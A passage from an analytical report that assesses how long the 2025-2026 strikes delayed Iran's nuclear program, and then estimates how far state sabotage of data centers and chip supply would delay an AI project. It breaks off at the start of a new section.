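More intelligence could not have fully settled how long the attacks delayed Iran. American University's *What damage did the US do to Iran's nuclear program* (2025) compares the physical damage to a puzzle, which analysts can solve with enough evidence, and the long-term effect on Iranian policy to a mystery, because Iran's leaders do not themselves know how they will adapt. Any estimate in years includes a guess about their choices, including how much money they will spend and whether they will risk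 another attack. The Pentagon's estimate of two years and Ben-Yishai's of three to five therefore deserve less confidence than the count of wrecked centrifuges.

### What each government had at stake

Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, both had an obvious interest in a long delay. Trump had ordered the American strikes and said at once that they had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. His envoy Steve Witkoff called the leak of the DIA report treasonous. Netanyahu had promised for decades that Iran would not get nuclear weapons, and he announced that Israel had brought the program "to ruin."

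By February 2026 Trump was arguing for a new war and had a reason to emphasize the threat from Iran. He said that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the war began, the White House again said that the 2025 strikes had obliterated the nuclear facilities. The intelligence agencies' estimate stayed at nine to twelve months throughout, which is one reason to trust it more than the public statements from Trump and the White House.

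Iranian officials also changed their account. They first called the damage "quite superficial", which helped the government look unbeaten, and later admitted that it was serious, which helped explain why enrichment had stopped. The IAEA wants its inspectors back, and the missing uranium is its best argument for their return. But no one disputes that the agency has been unable to count the uranium since June 2025.

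### What the 2026 attacks added

The IAEA reported on Iran's program before and after the main fighting of 2026. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) is dated February 27, the day before the war, and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) is dated June 4, about two weeks before the memorandum. Reuters (2026) found very little change between the two reports. The similarity is only weak evidence that the program itself changed little, because inspectors who cannot visit a site will report little change there even if it has been hit, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described the agency's loss of monitoring as nearly total.

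American intelligence agencies do not depend on inspectors, but two months of war did not change their estimate either. Slattery and colleagues say this is because the United States was mostly aiming at other things, and because the 2025 strikes had left few large nuclear targets that aircraft could easily and safely destroy. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's program, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach.

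Ben-Yishai's figure of three to five years is consistent with this because it covers both campaigns. He regarded the June 2025 attack as Israel's greatest achievement against Iran. The processing plant that Israel hit in March 2026 may have been important for turning uranium into a usable form, and its loss could make rebuilding take longer without delaying a first bomb.

Rubio and other officials argued that by destroying air defenses in the 2026 war, the United States had made it harder for Iran to protect its nuclear sites if it ever rushed for a bomb. If so, the war made such a rush easier to interrupt, without lengthening the time Iran would need to complete one. This advantage lasts only until Iran replaces the defenses. According to CSIS, Iran had previously needed about seven months to restore its S-300 air defense missiles.

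American officials also considered sending troops into the Isfahan tunnels to seize the uranium, an operation Slattery and colleagues call dangerous. Their willingness to consider it suggests they expected little from further bombing. Diluting the uranium, as the June memorandum envisaged, would have lengthened breakout time about as much as seizing it, without a raid. By December 2026 there was no sign that Iran had diluted it.

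## Whether the attacks made Iran more secretive or more determined

Critics of preventive strikes expect a bombed government to hide its program better and to want a weapon more. These claims need separate evidence, because a government can shut out inspectors without having decided to build a bomb. The loss of inspections in Iran since June 2025 is well documented, but Iran's intentions are much harder to establish.

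### What inspectors could see before the bombing

The IAEA was regularly inspecting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in November 2024, when its director general, Rafael Grossi, visited both (IAEA, 2024). Iran's most sensitive uranium was enriched to 60%. The IAEA thinks Iran held 440.9 kilograms of it on June 13, 2025, and inspectors had verified 432.9 of those.

Inspectors knew much less about what lay outside the declared plants. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to the agency. It also stopped following a rule that obliges a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule normally requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Four years before the bombing, the agency had already lost much of its ability to find hidden work. It also had unanswered questions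 about undeclared material, and on June 12, 2025, its board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

On the same day, Iran declared its new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors in at once. They were due to arrive on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day and the agency canceled the visit. In November 2026, the agency still did not know whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This is the clearest case of the attack preventing outsiders from getting information they were about to receive.

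### How access ended

The International Atomic Energy Agency first lost access because of the bombing, not because of a decision by Iran. It stopped its inspections when the bombing began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On June 25 Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the agency until the country's nuclear sites were secure (The Washington Times, 2025). President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law a week later.

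Iran then restored some access. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in late August, and on September 9 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to inspect every declared site, including the bombed ones. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran took no steps to carry it out and ended it on November 20, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information on the uranium. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the June attacks had left undamaged. The thirteenth was a power station in early construction and held no nuclear material. The IAEA reported that Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities.

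The war that began the next day ended most of this remaining access. Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in June and September 2026. Bushehr may be an exception because it runs on Russian fuel, which gives Iran more to lose by closing it to inspectors.

Iran says it keeps inspectors out because it fears another attack. In November 2026 it told other governments that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn what inspectors found, and that there was no guarantee it wouldn't use the information to choose targets. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state television, reports that Iran's ambassador complained that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect.

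The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Grossi told Iran in February 2026 that it could not make its treaty obligations depend on an end to threats.

Iran's fear is reasonable, but Iran also has a bargaining reason to keep the uranium's condition unknown. It would have less to trade in negotiations if inspectors found the uranium out of reach under collapsed tunnels, and an attacker might have a reason to strike if they found it within reach.

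The attacks seem to have caused most, but not all, of the loss of access since June 2025. Iran ended the Cairo agreement five months after the bombing, in response to a vote.

### Pickaxe Mountain

The best-known construction since the strikes is at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex in granite about two kilometers south of Natanz. Iran began it in 2020, after an explosion wrecked its centrifuge workshop. Iran's nuclear chief announced at the time that a larger hall for making advanced centrifuges would be built inside the mountain, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*. Sabotage therefore led Iran to dig there five years before the bombing. In 2021 Iran told the IAEA it intended to conduct nuclear activities at the site, but it has never let inspectors in.

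CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* uses satellite radar to track work at the site. It found heavy digging until April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then more activity on the roads than ever before. Between June and September 2025, Iran finished a security fence and strengthened several tunnel entrances. The entrances have a U-shaped bend, which stops a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and weakens the blast. By July 2026, Iran had laid concrete on the roads and around the entrances and was clearing excavated rock, which suggests that work had moved inside.

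The June strikes may have led Iran to fortify the site further and finish it sooner. But builders normally fit out tunnels after digging them, and the surge in traffic came seven months after the strikes, so some of this work might have happened on the same schedule anyway.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain what the tunnels are for. They could hold the centrifuge workshop announced in 2020, an enrichment plant, or equipment for turning uranium into metal. CSIS doubts that the site can enrich uranium yet, because it is still being built and the images show only construction vehicles. Israeli intelligence says that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there in the fall of 2025. Albright thinks this is likely, while CSIS could neither confirm nor refute it. Even if Israel is right, Iran may only have been storing the machines where bombs could not easily reach them.

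President Trump said on November 26, 2026, that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" at Pickaxe Mountain (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). This does not necessarily contradict CSIS, whose latest image is from August.

Construction also continued after the June memorandum, in which Iran promised to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear program. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reports little movement at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in the meantime. Mossad had reportedly expected this move to new sites.

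### Other buried sites

After the June attacks, Iran also reinforced with concrete an older tunnel complex near Natanz that dates from 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* suggests that Iran may have moved uranium or equipment there before the American strikes. It cites a truck leaving the area on June 18, but this is weak evidence of what the truck had been carrying.

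Satellite images of Taleghan 2, part of Iran's Parchin military site, show a metal cylinder 36 meters long under a domed roof. Its shape resembles chambers that Iran has used to test high explosives, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High-Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2*. The institute (2026) found that Iran was encasing the building in concrete by January 2026.

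If the cylinder is a test chamber, Taleghan 2 is more worrying than the tunnels, because a chamber like that is needed to design a bomb but not to run a power program. But construction began before the June 2025 war, so that war cannot have prompted it. Israel had destroyed the earlier building there in October 2024, and Iran may have been replacing what it lost.

The newest site is at Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Work became visible in December 2025, and the site had at least four active tunnel entrances by November 24, 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Newsweek that the layout resembles that of Iranian missile bases. Until there is better evidence, Behjatabad should not count as part of Iran's nuclear program.

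Iran itself announced Pickaxe Mountain, and analysts can follow the work at all of these sites in satellite images, which clearly show hardening. Iran is secretive mainly in refusing to let anyone see what is inside.

### Why lost monitoring makes both claims harder to test

To estimate how much the strikes delayed or accelerated Iran's program, an analyst needs to know how much uranium and how many working centrifuges Iran has now. In June 2026 the IAEA said it could not verify either amount or whether Iran had stopped enriching. It had seen activity at Natanz and Fordow in satellite images but could not tell its purpose.

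Eighteen months without any sign of secret nuclear work are also less reassuring than they would have been under regular inspection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Iran is secretly preparing to enrich uranium. If outsiders would have an 80% chance of noticing such work within a year, a year without a sighting should lower the analyst's estimate to about 5%. If they would have only a 30% chance of noticing it, the estimate should fall only to about 15%.

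Uncertainty can also lead to another attack. In Bas and Coe's model, a state that learns nothing about its rival's program grows more suspicious and may strike by mistake. American intelligence made a similar error about Iraq after inspectors left in 1998. Satellites and spies provide some of the missing information, but the $20 million reward suggests that the United States still wants more.

### Threats to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty

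Iran's public position on the bomb has not changed. *Iran parliament drafting NPT withdrawal bill* (Nirman, 2025) reports that on June 16, 2025, three days after Israel attacked, Iran's foreign ministry confirmed that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the NPT but repeated that Iran opposed weapons of mass destruction. When parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA nine days later, its speaker promised that the peaceful nuclear program would "move at a faster pace," but as far as outsiders know, enrichment stopped.

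Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows a member to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iranian politicians have repeatedly proposed leaving. Adnkronos' *Iran, Parliament takes first steps for NPT withdrawal* (2025) reported that a parliamentary committee drafted a bill in September 2025, after UN sanctions returned, but that parliament had not scheduled it. Iran International reported that withdrawal was "one of the preliminary options" in November, after the IAEA's resolution. The following March, Iranian media said that parliament would fast-track a bill "with triple urgency," but the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* noted that parliament had not met in person since the war began. DW reported that one member of parliament later called withdrawal the best response to American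 economic pressure.

Iran's threats to leave the treaty followed sanctions and diplomatic rebukes as well as bombing, so they seem to be a response to pressure in general. Analysts told DW that threatening to leave may give Iran more leverage than leaving would. Iran's parliament can act quickly when the leadership wants it to. It voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA within two weeks of the first Israeli strike, yet eighteen months later Iran is still in the treaty. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it was firmly committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allowed.

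Iran has not left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and leaving would have been the clearest public sign that it had decided to build a bomb. But staying in does not prove peaceful intent. Iraq stayed in after 1981 because membership helped it hide its program.

### A new supreme leader

The attacks of February 28, 2026, killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had suspended Iran's weapons program in 2003. By March 9 Iran had chosen his son to succeed him. Fortune's *U.S. intel assessment Iran regime change was unlikely* (2026) described the son as reputedly even more hardline. Before the war, American intelligence had concluded that neither a short nor a long campaign was likely to bring down the government.

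Arguments that strikes backfire usually assume that an attack changes a leader's mind, as it may have changed Saddam's, but an attack can also lead to a new leader. If Iran's new leader is more willing than his father was to build a bomb, the war will have made one more likely even if it changed nobody's mind. So far there is no public evidence that he has ordered one built.

The timing of the attacks may also matter to Iran's leaders. Israel struck in June 2025 while Iran was negotiating with the United States. Iran and the United States held another round of indirect talks on February 26, 2026, with technical discussions due the following week. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked. Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that negotiating does not protect the country from attack, which strengthens the case for a deterrent.

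### What intelligence agencies have concluded

American assessments do not indicate that Iran has decided to build a bomb. In May 2026, Reuters reported an estimate that Iran would need about a year to build one, but the estimate applied only if Iran's leaders chose to pursue a bomb, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

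A second assessment became public in July 2026, when the United States was bombing Iran again. *Intel Says U.S. Strikes Unlikely to Move Iran* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that new strikes were unlikely to affect Iran's government much or "soften its negotiating position." Analysts expected the two countries to remain in limbo between war and peace.

That judgment is a reason to doubt that further strikes would force Iran to accept a better agreement. It does not establish that bombing would never make Iran give up its nuclear program, and it does not address whether Iran wants a bomb.

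Israeli officials are more worried. One who helps choose targets told The Wall Street Journal that the latest air strikes had not done enough damage to work related to nuclear weapons. This suggests Israel thinks such work exists. But research on weapon components can go on for years without an order to build a weapon, as Iran's history of hedging shows.

### Whether the threat of another attack deters Iran

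Before the June 2025 strikes, Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute warned that attacking Iran could compel it to seek a deterrent, as he thought the 1981 raid had compelled Iraq to do. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's case for a weapon might be growing. The reasoning is strong, since two campaigns have hit a country that had the means to build a bomb but had not built one. But Iran could have a stronger reason to want a bomb without deciding to build one.

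Defenders of the strikes answer that rushing to build a bomb would be too dangerous for Iran. It would have to bring uranium, centrifuges and specialists together, and foreign intelligence might notice at any stage. Israel found and killed many of the scientists Iran would need, and the 2026 war damaged the air defenses that might protect the work. In early March 2026 an attack hit a vehicle outside Pickaxe Mountain. The Wall Street Journal, cited in WHMI's *Iran's hidden mountain nuclear site raises urgent threat*, described the attack as presumably Israeli. If so, Israel was watching the site closely enough to pick out a single vehicle.

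Iran's behavior fits this account. It is not known to have enriched any uranium since June 2025, and it has done little to repair the plants it lost. This behavior would also fit a government that doesn't currently want a bomb, or one that lacks the equipment to resume enrichment.

Pickaxe Mountain is better evidence, because Iran kept building there while the United States threatened to bomb it. Trump named the mountain as a possible target on July 13, 2026, and said about a week later that the United States would hit the area "pretty soon." In late November he was still promising to hit it if he ordered new strikes, so Iran may reasonably have begun to doubt his threats.

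The threat is also weaker against a site this deep. CSIS puts the reach of the largest American bunker buster at about 60 meters, while common estimates of the tunnels' depth run from 80 to 100 meters. The depth estimates are uncertain because analysts derive them from the amount of rock removed, which does not show whether a tunnel runs up or down. At Fordow, which is also deeper than the bombs can reach, the attackers aimed at a ventilation shaft, and Iran has presumably learned from that. The United States has few of these bombs left and might instead collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, which would block the site without destroying what is inside. CSIS considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable.

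Renewed strikes have probably discouraged Iran from rebuilding where aircraft can easily strike, and encouraged it to build deeper underground. The threat of further strikes may keep Iran from enriching uranium, but Iran also cites it as the reason for excluding the inspectors who could confirm that it isn't enriching.

### Comparison with Iraq after 1981

Iraq was still years from a bomb when Israel destroyed its reactor, so Saddam's determination could grow for a decade without producing one. Iran already has uranium enriched to 60% and knows how to build centrifuges, so a smaller increase in determination could produce a bomb much sooner. Because Iran could move faster, its restraint since June 2025 is stronger evidence of its intentions than restraint would have been in Iraq.

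The loss of foreign suppliers also matters less for Iran than it did for Iraq, which could not replace the reactor it lost and needed German help to make modern centrifuges. Iran designed its program to survive without suppliers, so export controls can slow its rebuilding but are unlikely to stop it.

Iraq could hide its program much more easily than Iran can. Inspectors visited the ruins at Tuwaitha while scientists worked nearby on a method that no foreign agency was looking for. Iran refuses to let anyone inspect its bombed sites, but commercial satellites photograph its tunnels and Israeli intelligence has penetrated its program for years. Iraq deceived inspectors into thinking they had a good view of its program. Everyone knows that inspectors see little in Iran, so governments are less likely to feel falsely secure and more likely to fear the worst.

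Iraq also had almost ten years before anyone bombed its nuclear program again, while Iran had eight months before the next war and has faced the threat of further strikes ever since. Iran is therefore a much better test than Iraq of whether constant pressure can stop a government from acting on a stronger desire for the bomb.

### Which earlier predictions have held

Several arguments made before 2025 implied what would happen if someone bombed Iran:

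| Argument | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reiter: bombed states disperse and hide their programs | Largely borne out, through lost inspections and reinforced tunnels, though outsiders know of no secret enrichment plant |
| Braut-Hegghammer: an attack may speed up an advanced program | No known sign of this |
| Braut-Hegghammer: strikes create a false sense of security | True of some political claims in 2025, but not of the intelligence estimates |
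| Braut-Hegghammer: repeated strikes are not a lasting solution | Consistent with events, since a second war left Iran with its uranium and no settlement |
| Supporters of buying time: delay allows some other event to end the program | Not so far, as the government survived the death of its leader |

The evidence on secrecy already supports Reiter, although Iran had begun restricting inspections and digging at Pickaxe Mountain before the attacks. The conclusion about acceleration could still change, because a secret program may not have been detected yet. Eighteen months after the 1981 raid, Jafar's office was already working on enrichment in secret, and the CIA still saw no weapons program in Iraq the following year. American and Israeli agencies watch Iran far more closely than anyone watched Iraq, which makes a hidden effort on that scale less likely. But Iran could hide a smaller effort,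 because a few hundred centrifuges could do the work that Iraq needed whole factories to attempt.

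## How far sabotage would set back an AI project

Preventive strikes have mostly targeted nuclear programs, but some strategists expect states to attack AI projects for similar reasons. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate AI, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

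Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled a superintelligence might develop weapons that nobody else could resist. Mazarr's essay for the research organization RAND, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their comparison of this advantage to the conquistadors' over the Aztecs. A state that lost control of a superintelligence might endanger everyone. In either case, rivals have a reason to act before the project succeeds, as Begin thought Israel had in 1981.

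MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the proposal's ladder of escalation, which runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities. In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, which urged American policymakers to simulate when and how they might act to keep China from building AI of roughly human ability.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. Damaging a data center may well be easy, but their argument depends on the damage delaying the whole project, and the evidence for that is weaker.

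### What an AI project can lose and what survives

An AI developer needs compute, the specialized chips and data centers that train and run its models. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports estimates that one American site has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. The chips can't run without electricity and cooling, but if an attack damages the power supply and spares the chips, the owner can repair the site or move the chips to another building.

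Fewer than a dozen plants make the most advanced AI chips or package them with memory, and these plants would take years to replace. They supply many data centers, so destroying them would affect every project that depends on their chips.

Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Weights are computer files, so a developer that keeps copies elsewhere can lose a data center without losing its model. Iraq could not back up its Osirak reactor in this way. A rival may also have a stolen copy of the weights. Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

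A project also keeps its algorithms and most of its staff after an attack on its data center. Researchers who know how to train a model can do so again on other chips. If they were killed or frightened away, the project could lose practical experience, as Albright thought Iran had because of the killings, but part of that knowledge is already in the project's code and records.

### A model of strikes on compute

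One researcher estimated the possible delay with a quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese compute. The model starts from how much "effective compute" a country would need to build an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or a superintelligence. Effective compute depends on both chips and algorithms, so it doubles if a new method can train an equally good AI with half the computing.

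The researcher then projected how much compute each country would have. In the model, China has about 14% of the world's AI compute, and its share falls to 9% by the time of an attack because the United States partly cuts off imports, smuggling and remote access. The researcher also assumed that more compute speeds up progress in algorithms, since researchers can run more experiments and more AI assistants. To simulate an attack, the researcher removed compute from the projection and calculated how much later the country would reach its goal.

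| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Data centers holding 50% to 90% of a country's compute | Very little delay, because new data centers soon replace the loss |
| Chip supply only | Nearly ten times as much delay at its peak, but only for an early attack |
| Data centers and chip supply together | Not much more delay at its peak, but the attack remains useful until later in AI's development |
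| Both, then 90% of the compute added each month | Much more delay than a single attack |

Overall, the researcher estimates that sabotage would delay an AI project by roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

An attack on chip supply does the most harm early, when a project still has most of its chips to buy. By the time its models are visibly dangerous, the project may already have enough chips. Kreps and Fuhrmann found a similar problem with attacks on nuclear programs, which can be most effective early, when the attackers have the least evidence of a threat.

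The two countries are not equally exposed. The United States has far more compute, so China would need to destroy more targets, and Chinese forces are less able to reach them. China also depends on imported or smuggled Nvidia chips, so attacking the Taiwanese plants that make them would damage its own projects as well as American ones. The United States would have even less reason to attack those plants, since it is their main customer. It could more easily strike data centers in China, but China could still add new ones.

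### One scenario worked through

A simplified version of the model shows why destroying data centers alone achieves so little. In this version, a country's compute grows 2.5-fold each year, a rate invented for illustration. If the country has 1 unit on the day of the attack, it plans to have 2.5 units after one year and 6.25 after two.

An attack destroys 90% of its compute, but every new data center still opens on schedule. After *t* years the country has 2.5^*t* − 0.9 units. The table compares this with an attack that also cuts the supply of new chips by 90%, and with one that destroys 90% of those remaining chips as they arrive:

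| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Data centers destroyed once | 1.6 | 5.4 | 14.7 |
| Chip supply also cut by 90% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| New compute also destroyed as it arrives | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the country has more compute one year after the attack than it had before, but it is still about six months behind schedule. After two years it is only about two months behind, because most of its compute by then is new.

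Cutting a country's chip supply leaves it with only a tenth of the compute it planned, which puts it two and a half years behind for as long as the chip plants are out of action. If attacks on new data centers continue, it has only a quarter of its original compute after three years.

Even then, research can continue. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year (another invented figure), they would be 27 times as efficient after three years, and the country would have more than six times as much effective compute as on the day of the attack. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than that with so few chips for experiments, but they would still improve, so the full model shows a delay rather than a permanent stop.

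A separate rule of thumb gives a similar figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. If so, an attack that permanently cut a country's compute to a tenth of what it had planned would set it back by about one to two years.

### What could shorten or lengthen the delay

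After an attack, a government could take compute from other users and give it to its leading AI company. In the model, that company receives nine-tenths of the surviving compute and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from an attack on both data centers and chip supply.

Suppose the leading company has 20% of the country's compute. Under the model's assumptions, it initially spends 37% of its share on serving customers, which leaves 12.6% of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's compute. If the company receives nine-tenths of what remains and uses it all for research, it has 9% of the original total, so its research compute has fallen by less than 30%.

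Attacking only the chip supply can even leave the attacker worse off, because the existing data centers survive. In this example, the government could raise the company's research compute from 12.6% of the national total to 90%, and the shortage of new chips would take some time to outweigh that gain.

Whether a government would do this depends on the politics of an attack, but the calculation also leaves out practical difficulties. Chips spread across many small data centers are less useful for training one large model than the same number in one place. Companies would also have to stop serving customers, at great cost to the economy.

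Other assumptions make the model underestimate the delay. In the model, the country keeps building as planned, although the researcher expects investors and insurers to be wary of data centers that might be bombed. A government could take over the funding, but it could not buy equipment that manufacturers had not yet made. In 2025, Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that many data center components were on back order for several years. If dozens of sites needed the same parts at once, some repairs could take longer than the model allows.

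The researcher expects an attack to involve at least several dozen targets, including data centers and chip plants, some of which might need several strikes each. Mazarr writes of hundreds of AI-related targets and thinks neither the United States nor China could hit that many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

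The scenario with the longest delay would require the attacker to attack again every month. Eisenstadt's policy of repeated attacks, or "mowing the grass," was hard to sustain even against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Repeatedly attacking the United States or China would mean fighting a long war with a nuclear power.

### Cheap attacks on single data centers

The best-known estimate of how long sabotage could disable one data center comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. According to Perrigo, they concluded that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of service for six months to a year. Their year of research included interviews with national security officials and a visit to a data center with former special forces. They also learned of an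 attempted attack on a component at another AI data center that would have shut the facility down for months had it succeeded.

The public version of the report leaves out how the $20,000 attack would work, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The long repair time is plausible because China makes many of the parts. The report warns that China might hold back replacements if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence.

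Losing one data center for a year would delay an AI project by less than a year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the big American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute this year. A $2 billion site is about 0.3% of that. A company that lost one of ten similar sites would lose a tenth of its compute and could move its most important work to the other nine.

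The danger would be much greater if many data centers had the same weakness. An attacker could then disable them at the same time, and their owners would compete for the same spare parts. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites might prove impossible to secure properly after construction. That does not mean one cheap attack would work at dozens of sites, and once the first attacks became known, operators would check other sites for the same weakness.

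Covert sabotage could instead spoil a model's training. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so they can restart from a recent copy after an obvious failure. Sabotage that goes unnoticed sets the project back further. If someone corrupts a three-month training run at the end of the first month and the developer doesn't notice until the run ends, the project loses two months of work. That delay is serious in a close race but small over five years.

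There is no good estimate of how long a campaign of such attacks could last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges for more than a year before anyone identified it, but it disrupted enrichment for less than a year.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

The Iran war gave the first clear example of how quickly large data centers recover from physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. Another drone came down near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said the strikes caused structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

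404 Media reported that about 60 AWS services failed in the region. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Customers who had prepared for losing one zone had no guarantee that their systems would survive losing two.

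Repairs to the buildings were slow. On April 30 AWS still expected those in the Emirates to take several months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services there, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). By then AWS had found damage in several Bahraini zones, which was more than its backup systems could withstand, InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported.

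Most customers recovered much sooner than the data centers did, according to AWS, by restoring backups or copying their data to other regions. The company as a whole hardly suffered. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS had record revenue in the second quarter and that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but had not said when full service would return.

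Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, so the attack was not an attempt to delay an AI project. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data center in the Emirates, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, but did not strike it.

The attacks are better evidence about repair times than about AI. They suggest that the Gladstone report's estimate of six months to a year is reasonable, and even optimistic for a badly damaged building. They also show that work can move while a building stays closed. But moving a bank's website takes far fewer servers than moving the training of an advanced model. An AI company that lost its largest data center might find no other with enough free chips, and would then have to displace customers or wait.

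### When a short delay matters

A delay of a year or two could decide a close race. Suppose one country is a year ahead and its rival's attack sets it back 18 months. The rival is now six months ahead, unless the first country retaliates. If retaliation also sets the rival back 18 months, the first country is a year ahead again and both have lost time. A country five years behind would gain little from one such attack, because it would still be three and a half years behind.

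Astral Codex Ten estimated that China was one to two years behind the United States in late 2025, which is close enough for a successful attack on American AI projects to matter. But the attack most likely to cause a delay that long would target the chip supply, which China also needs. If China could steal the leading American model instead, it might close the gap without delaying anyone.

Short delays could matter more if AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then be worth much more than it is now. The MIRI paper quotes Hendrycks on the possibility of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, which he calls an "intelligence recursion." He expects it to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it.

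Suppose two projects begin at the same level, and automated research doubles a project's pace every three months. One project starts automating today and the other six months from now. After a year, the first has done about 65 months' worth of work at the old pace and the second about 19, so a six-month difference in starting dates has produced a gap of almost four years' work. In this example, sabotage that delayed the first project by six months would prevent that gap.

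Sabotage would have to be severe to set an AI project back much. The compute model assumes diminishing returns, so a project that loses half its chips keeps more than half its research speed. For example, if speed were proportional to compute raised to the power 0.4, an invented figure, a project that lost half its compute would keep 76% of its speed. It would keep 40% after losing 90%, and 16% after losing 99%. The automated researchers are AI models, so the project could restart them from copies on its remaining chips. It would also keep any better algorithms they had already found.

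The attacker would need to know when the recursion had begun and act within months, and a project that moved fast enough might finish before anyone struck it. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough, and sees no obvious threshold for an attack.

Mazarr also expects progress to be too gradual and uneven for one country to gain a sudden monopoly on power. New scientific ideas would still need testing, and new weapons would still need factories. If he is right, a year's delay would deny the targeted country a year of partial advantages, which hardly justifies risking nuclear war. But if Hendrycks is right that a few months of automated research could produce superintelligence, the same delay might determine which country gets it first.

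## Whether sabotage would make an AI project more secret and more determined

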